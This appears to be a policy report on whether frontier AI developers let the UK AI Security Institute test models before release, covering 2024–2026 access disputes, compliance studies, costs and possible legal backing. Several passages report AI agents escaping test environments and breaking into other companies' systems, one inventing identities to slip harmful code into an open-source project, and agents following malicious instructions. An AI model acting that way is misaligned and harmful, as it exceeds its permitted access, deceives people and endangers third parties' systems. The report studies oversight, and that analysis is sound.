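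Recent incidents suggest that a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from its test environments. The Accord comes closest to covering this risk, because its controls apply during training and extend to unintended access. But its auditors would report to members of the company's own board.

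## What happened when developers or governments held models back

Developers have given models to AISI late, published little about their tests and, at least once, released a model AISI had not examined. Since the summer of 2026, the US government has also had a say in whether AISI sees an American model.

### Slow access in 2024 and a missing document in 2025

In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most leading developers had still not let the British institute test a model before release. Google DeepMind had gone furthest toward allowing this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

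That June, Anthropic gave AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it, so its brief earlier delay was probably due more to working out a procedure than to unwillingness. Clegg's objection was harder to overcome, because a company that deals with several governments has good reason to put its home government first.

The next dispute was over Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and fifteen other companies had promised to publish safety frameworks and to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. Google called the release experimental, though the public could already use the model. About three weeks later it published a short card, which critics said had too little detail to show how dangerous the model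 might be.

That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that AISI and other bodies had tested the model. The commitments are loose enough for both sides to have a case. Companies need only explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so a company that involved no outsiders could say so and still comply.

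### Scoring the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure compliance more systematically. They built a detailed scoring scheme from the eight commitments that companies made to President Biden's White House from 2023 onwards, and graded sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The average there was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

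These grades measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would score zero. The 17% is hard to interpret because some secrecy about security is sensible. The overall average is more worrying, because most of the other commitments are easier to discuss in public.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practices from all the others would have scored only 52%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and they measure the quality of the promises, not whether companies keep them.

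Neither study measured how often governments got to test a model before its release. Outsiders cannot calculate this because ministers will not list the models AISI has examined. The best evidence on access therefore comes from the few refusals that became public.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-purpose model in the same class as Mythos, on 9 June 2026. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the government cited national security, and the two sides disagreed about a suspected jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards).

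Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying with the US order, although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. The restrictions were temporary. To end them, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access to its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

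On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. By mid-July, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House described this as voluntary, but Anthropic had just lost all its customers for two models because of a legal order, and other developers had seen it happen. RUSI calls the episode a reminder that governments can also order developers to do what they offer to do voluntarily.

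In July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, as Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reported. In April, however, AISI had been the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star, and it was still able to test Mythos 5 in July.

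### Mythos 5.1 without a British test

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations. It has the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.1, but lets vetted researchers do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had given access to similar American organisations. ITPro notes that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out.

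AISI could presumably have used Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but only with its safeguards on.

Anthropic did not explain why it had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to AISI. In its launch announcement, it said only that the model was limited to American organisations for now and that it was working with the US government to widen access, "as quickly as possible", to partners in the US and abroad (Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). That restriction is the closest thing to a stated reason, but it is incomplete because AISI had tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted to selected American organisations (Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

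AISI's July test of Mythos 5 and other models suggests another possible reason. AISI gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17. In one run, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a genuine open-source project, inventing identities to win over a maintainer. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

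In August Anthropic accepted that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, and it paused some external cyber evaluations. AISI may have lost access to Mythos 5.1 because of that pause. Less charitably, Anthropic may have disliked the publicity. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, though reports that American testers did get access make a general pause somewhat less likely.

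Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulation, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. That would be a large improvement, but because of the missed test, AISI did not check it before the launch. AISI was well placed to do so because it had just seen the older model misbehave.

British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, and Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, describes fears that only Washington would review the most advanced models. The government's public response was much milder. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release. OpenAI was therefore still cooperating fully when Anthropic was not.

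### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

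A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. It also wanted to go first "because they're American companies", and the official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The security reason is plausible. A model that is very good at finding software flaws might find some in American government networks, and officials would want to fix those before anyone else had the model. But this justifies keeping a close ally waiting only if a leak from AISI was a serious possibility, and AISI had already held at least two such models. The reason is weaker still for models already on general release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) suggests that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had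 launched on 22 September.

The White House formally asked for first access rather than a ban, but in practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a developer gives Washington a model on 1 September and plans to release it on the 30th. If the American review takes 25 days, AISI has less than a week for its own tests. If the review lasts until the 30th, AISI can't start testing until the day customers get the model, which is too late for the developer to fix any problems AISI finds before release.

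Several accounts conflate the September events. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, prompting Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Politico described a request, and reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Mythos 5.1 was also released more than three weeks before anyone reported the request.

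| Question | What the parties have said or done | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Why did AISI not get Mythos 5.1? | Anthropic said access was limited to American organisations while it worked with the US government | Whether Washington asked for this, or Anthropic decided alone |
| When did the White House make its request? | Politico reported it on 24 September | Whether it came before the release on 1 September |
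| Was the policy new? | An American official said it applied to every new frontier model | Whether US agencies had finished with GPT-6 Astra before AISI tested it |
| Did OpenAI comply? | OpenAI declined to comment | Which models, if any, it held back |

The second question matters most. If the request came before 1 September, Anthropic was probably doing what the US government wanted. If it came later, Anthropic had already left AISI out, either by its own choice or because of some other understanding with the government.

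### Access restored, with no penalty

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the administration. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), so the American reasons for the change are unclear.

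The interruption is usually given as 17 days, the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it, so the interruption was longer. For Mythos 5.1, at least 40 days passed between the release and the reversal. The reversal only removed an American objection, and developers were still as free to refuse AISI as they had been in 2023.

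Butcher lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models AISI could see again, but Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Either the request was broader than first reported, or it also discouraged a company it did not name.

The day after the reversal, Narayan was due to argue in a speech that developers must improve their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. On 13 October the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta about how they work with AISI (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave evidence next, alongside senior civil servants. In September he had acknowledged that AISI lacked access to Anthropic's model. The committee's November report says that firms in the United States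 and China, beyond the reach of British law, develop most of the leading models.

Anthropic suffered no penalty for leaving AISI out, and Britain had none ready to impose. No bank, insurer or cloud provider had agreed to refuse business over a missing AISI test. Ministers could have criticised the company in public, but they needed its cooperation for the next model and praised the relationship instead. In June, by contrast, when Lutnick objected to who was using Anthropic's models, the company shut them down for everyone.

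### A quick recovery or a foreign veto

On a hopeful reading, the arrangement survived a hard test. One developer withheld one model from AISI and the US government asked for more to be withheld, but British diplomacy restored AISI's access within weeks. This suggests that Washington sees some value in AISI's tests, or at least in good relations with London. The Straits Times interpreted the reversal as a sign that the US was softening its position on international safety work. OpenAI's cooperation over GPT-6 Astra also shows that the problem did not extend to every developer. A voluntary body can survive occasional lapses, as the ASA routinely does.

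On the other reading, the episode revealed that the White House had been able to block AISI's access all along. AISI regained access because the White House changed its mind. No developer publicly resisted the request, and Britain had no legal right to insist on access. The administration withdrew its objection after a few weeks, but it could raise it again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. They suggest that it do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as helping British firms that check AI systems for others.

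The two readings agree on most of the facts, and the second explains them better. A quick recovery is good evidence about American policy in October 2026 but weak evidence about how AISI would fare in a longer dispute, such as one over trade or defence. A third reading is that Washington only wanted to test first and never meant to shut Britain out. The veto would then be less alarming, but AISI could still test before release only if American agencies finished in time.

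If AISI tests most major American models before release over the next year, what happened in September will look like an accident of a new and disorganised policy. But the British government's secrecy about AISI's tests will make this hard to check.

### How far this resembles leaving a self-regulator

Anthropic's decision resembles Northern & Shell's departure from the press regulator in 2011. In both cases a large company stopped submitting to outside scrutiny, suffered no visible consequences, and showed its competitors that they could do the same. Both overseers depended on the goodwill of the firms they examined, so neither could respond forcefully without risking more of that goodwill.

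But Northern & Shell left the press regulator altogether, whereas Anthropic withheld one model and kept working with AISI on other things. American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, so it may still have been tested externally. AISI also lost no income, unlike the press regulator.

AISI's position is worse in another respect. Northern & Shell was one of many publishers, but only a few companies build the most capable models, and a single US government request reached two of them.

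The comparison fails most clearly over who decides whether to cooperate. Richard Desmond's company left the press regulator for its own reasons, and no foreign government could have told British publishers to leave. A developer that wants to cooperate with AISI may be unable to if its own government objects. The City's banks and brokers used their power over bidders to support the Takeover Panel. The White House has comparable power over American developers, and in September it used it to keep AISI waiting.

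## What testing costs a developer, and who could penalise refusal

Anthropic left AISI out of one test in September 2026 and suffered no visible penalty. Other developers face the same choice before every release. Under the earlier formulas, they will keep taking part if the burden of a test, minus its benefits, is smaller than the loss they expect from refusing.

### The price of a two-week delay

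Delay is the easiest cost to estimate. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50bn a year at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). If a government test delayed OpenAI's next model by two weeks and the company earned nothing in that time, it would lose 2/52 of $50bn, or about $1.9bn.

The real loss should be far smaller, because customers would keep paying for the existing models. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10% from its first day, the delay would cost about $190m. OpenAI would also save the cost of running the new model for two weeks. A test that overlaps with the developer's own checks may add no delay.

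OpenAI could lose more than this upper bound of $1.9bn if a rival launched a better model in those two weeks and kept the customers it won. But those customers would have to account for almost 4% of OpenAI's revenue and stay away for a year. This could happen in a very close race, when a developer is also most tempted to skip a test.

Staff time probably costs much less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Even if each interview took an employee a whole day, the total would be only about 15 working days. Collecting the internal data and checking the report for secrets presumably took longer.

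### The delays Anthropic chose

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay describing three separate delays, which some headlines merged into a six-week delay to a release. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) makes clear that the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passages on the other two delays.

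| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not good enough |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | Not stated | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring |

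Amodei called these delays costly and said no particular incident had prompted the six-week one. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose by about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This suggests that investors will not automatically punish a developer for slowing down, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the shares had been on the market for less than two weeks and there were rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption.

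A company that volunteers for a six-week delay cannot easily argue that a two-week delay for a government test would be ruinous. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. However, it chose these delays and can end them when it likes, whereas a delay for outside testing depends on someone else. Amodei hopes that rivals will follow and that Congress will eventually require them to, so Anthropic may see the burden as temporary.

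Developers have been less willing to fall behind a careless rival. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar clause, on the reasoning that Anthropic would add little to a danger somebody else had already created.

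That reasoning has some force, because a careful company achieves little if a careless one takes all its customers. But the company that wants to relax its rules also decides whether the conditions for doing so are met. If every developer promises only to be somewhat safer than the worst, the worst developer sets the standard for all of them. These clauses concern safeguards, but a developer could make the same argument against testing as soon as one rival stops submitting models.

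### The redacted METR report

Outside scrutiny can also expose trade secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

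The terms of the review allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information and METR to disclose any removals. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the central question of whether AI is helping to build its own successors.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for the full version on 27 November. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. She wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

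The committee's chair replied the same day, accepting that there was a case against publication but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the better argument on this narrow point, since rivals would not see a document that the committee kept secret. Anthropic could reply that every extra copy adds to the risk of a leak. Even specialist evaluators are targets for hackers. In a security update, METR (2026) described two incidents that year that it considered near-misses. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

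AISI's tests should expose fewer of a developer's secrets, because AISI does not learn how the leading models are trained. Its testers would learn more from the tests if they knew this, but developers have a commercial reason to limit their access.

The refusal does not seem to have affected Anthropic's dealings with AISI. White praised the partnership in the letter, and the day before, a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that AISI had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). A developer can evidently refuse a request from one part of the British state and stay on good terms with another.

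An outside evaluator may also publish something the developer dislikes. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Anthropic continued to work with METR, and the finding seems to have done the company little harm.

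That may be because experts have not agreed on how to measure these risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for auditors to check, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A developer can therefore dispute an unwelcome result without looking unreasonable. A result from a test with an agreed pass mark would be much harder to dispute, so better tests could make developers more reluctant to take part.

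### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI hired METR to investigate the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

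OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company also described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

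The three researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to the press and worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving auditors less access.

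Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator could still share something that company policy forbids. Either way, the dispute probably makes outside testing less informative, because an engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs may answer an evaluator's questions narrowly or check with a lawyer first. The developer would still be honouring its agreement, and the evaluator might never know what it had missed. But a company that couldn't control what its staff shared would be more reluctant to let evaluators in.

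### What a developer gets in return

AISI and CAISI offer security testing at public expense, by people who may know classified facts about weapons and cyberattacks. A developer can't easily buy that elsewhere. Companies want outside help with security and risk assessment. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish details such as its computing power or training methods. It therefore gave METR "employee-like access" and also worked with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It said evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate.

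This shows that testing has value, but it also gives developers an alternative to AISI. A company can hire its own evaluators and negotiate what they may publish.

Testing may also improve a developer's reputation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that other companies became interested in the practice once candidates cited it when turning them down. He thinks customers sometimes have a similar effect. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the claim, but competition for scarce researchers is a plausible motive. Anthropic should value this benefit more than most companies do. Yet Anthropic left AISI out in September, possibly under pressure from Washington.

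A developer that gets sued could point to a government test as evidence of reasonable care. Refusing one might count against it even if its rivals also refused. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lost cargo because their boats had no working radio to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried one. But if AISI told a developer about a flaw and the developer released the model anyway, a claimant could use the record of the test to show that the developer knew about the flaw.

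### Who could refuse to do business with a hold-out

A developer depends on other companies for computing power, customers and money. These companies could act as gatekeepers, but none of those discussed below is publicly known to have turned a developer away for lacking a government test.

| Possible gatekeeper | Competes with developers or owns stakes in them | Would competition law obstruct a joint refusal? |
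|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Often both | Yes, severely |
| Government buyers | Usually neither | Rarely; a government sets its own buying rules |
| Large business customers | Sometimes | Yes, if competitors agree on it together |
| Insurers | Mostly neither, apart from ordinary investments | Yes |
| Investors | Own stakes by definition | Possibly, if they agree to withhold money |
| Stock exchanges | Neither | Less of a problem, since one exchange can act alone |

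**Cloud and chip suppliers** have the most power. A frontier developer that lost its data centres could not train its next model or serve its customers. Cloud companies have dropped customers before. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021 because it thought Parler was failing to remove calls for violence. But Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI, and the chip company Nvidia has invested in several developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build their own models, so Google, for example, would have to judge itself and its rivals as well as a company it has invested in.

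Cutting off a developer completely would also hurt everyone who uses its existing models, so the threat is hard to believe. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell other companies' models through their cloud services, and could instead decline to offer a model that had skipped a test. This narrower sanction would resemble cold-shouldering, which excludes an offender only from takeovers. It would be weaker, because the developer could still sell the model directly.

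**Government buyers** can act without anyone else's agreement. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This showed how severely a government customer can penalise a developer, although it penalised Anthropic for placing too many restrictions on its models. The British government could refuse to buy any model that AISI had not tested, but its contracts are probably too small a share of any large developer's revenue for this to matter much unless other governments did the same.

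Many **large business customers** will not buy software from a company without an independent report on its security controls, although no general law requires one. They could also refuse to buy untested AI models, but without a certificate or a public list of tested models, they would have to take the developer's word that a model had been tested. The government could make customers far better able to penalise refusal by publishing such a list, even if it kept the test results secret.

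**Insurers** helped to keep American nuclear operators in their industry's inspection scheme. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. If an insurer excludes these claims for every developer, being tested won't help a developer get cover. An insurer that offered cheaper cover for tested models would give developers a reason to take part, but it would need to see the results. The largest developers might also do without insurance and pay claims themselves.

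**Investors** can sell a developer's shares, but most cannot find out whether it skipped a test. The rise in Anthropic's share price after it announced its delays suggests that investors may sometimes reward caution, though they have not made testing a condition of investing. A **stock exchange** could require testing through its listing rules. In the United States, the securities regulator must approve such a rule, and courts can overturn the approval. In December 2024, a federal appeals court overturned the approval of Nasdaq's board diversity rule because the rule did not fit the purposes of securities law. An exchange would also worry that a strict rule would drive companies to a competitor.

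### Why gatekeepers cannot simply agree

A company that refuses business on its own usually faces little risk under competition law. When Parler sued Amazon, alleging a conspiracy with Twitter, a judge declined to order Amazon to restore Parler's service. But as with newspapers refusing misleading adverts, a refusal works well only if competitors refuse too, and agreements between competitors to refuse business are suspect under competition law.

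American courts have been unsympathetic to industries that enforce good behaviour through boycotts. In the 1930s a guild of dress designers agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their members' designs. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, holding that copying, even if wrong, did not excuse the boycott. In 1978 it ruled against a society of engineers whose members refused to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the Court would not consider safety as a justification. Insurers are partly exempt from American antitrust law, but the exemption does not cover boycotts.

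In Britain, the General Insurance Standards Council's Rule F42 ran into the same problem. A joint refusal by cloud companies would be even harder to defend, because Google and Microsoft sell models that compete with those they would be excluding. Their position would be easier to defend if a government body set the test, applied it equally to their own models, and left each company to decide how to respond to the result. But each company would then be tempted to keep serving the developer while the others refused.

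Governments can remove the obstacle. British ministers may exempt an agreement from the Competition Act for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", as they did in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. They have not done this for AI testing, and a British exemption would not protect an American cloud company from a lawsuit in the United States.

### Models that anyone can download

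Even if every large cloud company agreed to drop developers who refused testing, a developer could still publish its model's weights, as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have done. Anyone with suitable computers could then run the model, and a customer renting chips would not have to tell the cloud company which model it was using. The cloud company would have no contract with the developer to cancel. Such a developer would be in the same position as David King, who bought his Rangers shares without money from the City.

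Businesses use these models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, a downloadable model from Alibaba. The more often companies make that choice, the more a tested developer stands to lose from each delay. A developer that never joined the arrangement can therefore still weaken it.

However, publishing a model also makes it easier to test, because nobody needs the developer's permission. In September 2025, CAISI reported on several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that software agents built on one of them were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. A result like that might deter a cautious bank from using the model, but it comes too late to prevent a release, and people who have already downloaded the model can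 keep using it.

Chinese competition also gives American developers an argument against slowing down. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because, he writes, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. He concludes that the two countries probably need an agreement.

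The argument that delay helps Chinese rivals catch up is much stronger against a slowdown of several years than against a two-week test. A developer three months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival would still be about 11 weeks ahead after waiting for AISI to finish. American rivals are often closer, so a developer that complains about China may actually be worried about an American competitor.

Exclusion could still work against some downloadable models. The largest need more chips than most businesses own, so many customers use them through a cloud company that has already installed them. That company could remove an untested model from its service, and some customers would choose a different model rather than install the untested one themselves. Exclusion would not work against smaller models, or stop users willing to rent chips and set up a large model themselves.

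## Laws that could back or replace voluntary testing

Other companies are unlikely to punish a developer that skips an AISI test, so any serious penalty would probably have to come from the state. British ministers have talked about a law on frontier AI since 2024 without passing one. Several American states and the European Union have such laws, but none requires a developer to give every new model to a government tester before release.

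### The bill that Britain kept promising

In February 2024 Rishi Sunak's government wanted to delay AI laws but said it would consider binding rules for companies building the most powerful systems. Computer Weekly reported that the government thought voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from these systems. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee then asked ministers what would trigger a law, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it.

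Labour won that July's election with a manifesto promising binding regulation for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said Labour would work to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, according to a briefing by the campaign group ControlAI. In its reply to the committee, the government agreed that a law was needed. It promised to consult on one shortly and to put AISI on a statutory footing, as Radmore reported in *Government responds on governance of AI*. Keir Starmer left office in 2026 without doing so, and AISI still has no legal power to access a model.

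Ministers had changed their emphasis by then. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that regulators should oversee nearly all AI systems "at the point of use". Under that approach, a medical regulator would check an AI system that reads scans. The approach works less well for a general-purpose model that can help with a cyberattack, because the attacker will not use the model in a regulated setting.

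In May an MP pointed out that even Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, wanted mandatory vetting of models before release, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. Narayan, the minister answering MPs, mentioned "ongoing conversations on further policy". In June a peer complained that "wait and see" had led only to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

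### Pressure after the summer's incidents

Around the time Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI's own tests got into systems they were not meant to reach. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

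Three days later, Narayan's ministerial statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), announced no testing law. Narayan argued that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. The government would spend £115m on AI biosecurity and on a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It would also consider whether its cyber-security rules should cover autonomous systems in more detail. If Narayan was right about the cause, better security was a sensible first response. But developers had not followed those practices voluntarily, which is also an argument for requiring them.

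Two groups of parliamentarians then asked for much more. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), called for a new AI law and a single regulator able to enforce it. The next day, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support a superintelligence ban proposed by Alex Sobel, the committee's chair. The government said a ban was not the right approach.

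Neither proposal is mainly about testing. The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrates on harms such as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. It also objects that developers can pass legal liability to the less powerful organisations that use their systems. Parliament could pass an ambitious AI law on those subjects without changing AISI's access to models.

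On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was less open to legislation at the Labour conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

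John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law, as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. The argument is also irrelevant to AISI, because companies train most of the leading models abroad and sell them in Britain.

Narayan made a better case in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He said early laws to protect child workers achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but thought expert institutions mattered too. The factory example supports funding AISI, but the 1833 Act also gave inspectors a legal right to enter the mills, and AISI has no similar right.

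### Ten gaps in the Commons report

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689) on 18 November. The committee's Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members praised AISI but identified ten gaps in the British framework. A legal right for AISI to see models would completely fill only one of them.

| Gap identified by the committee | Would a right of access for AISI fill it? |
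|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | No |
| Statutory powers for model access | Yes |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Partly; a test of the model does not show how the company built it |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | No, though early access to internal models would help |
| Safety evidence before release | Partly; AISI would produce some of it |
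| Mandatory incident reporting | No |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | No |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights | No, though AISI could warn ministers |
| Liability and redress | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No |

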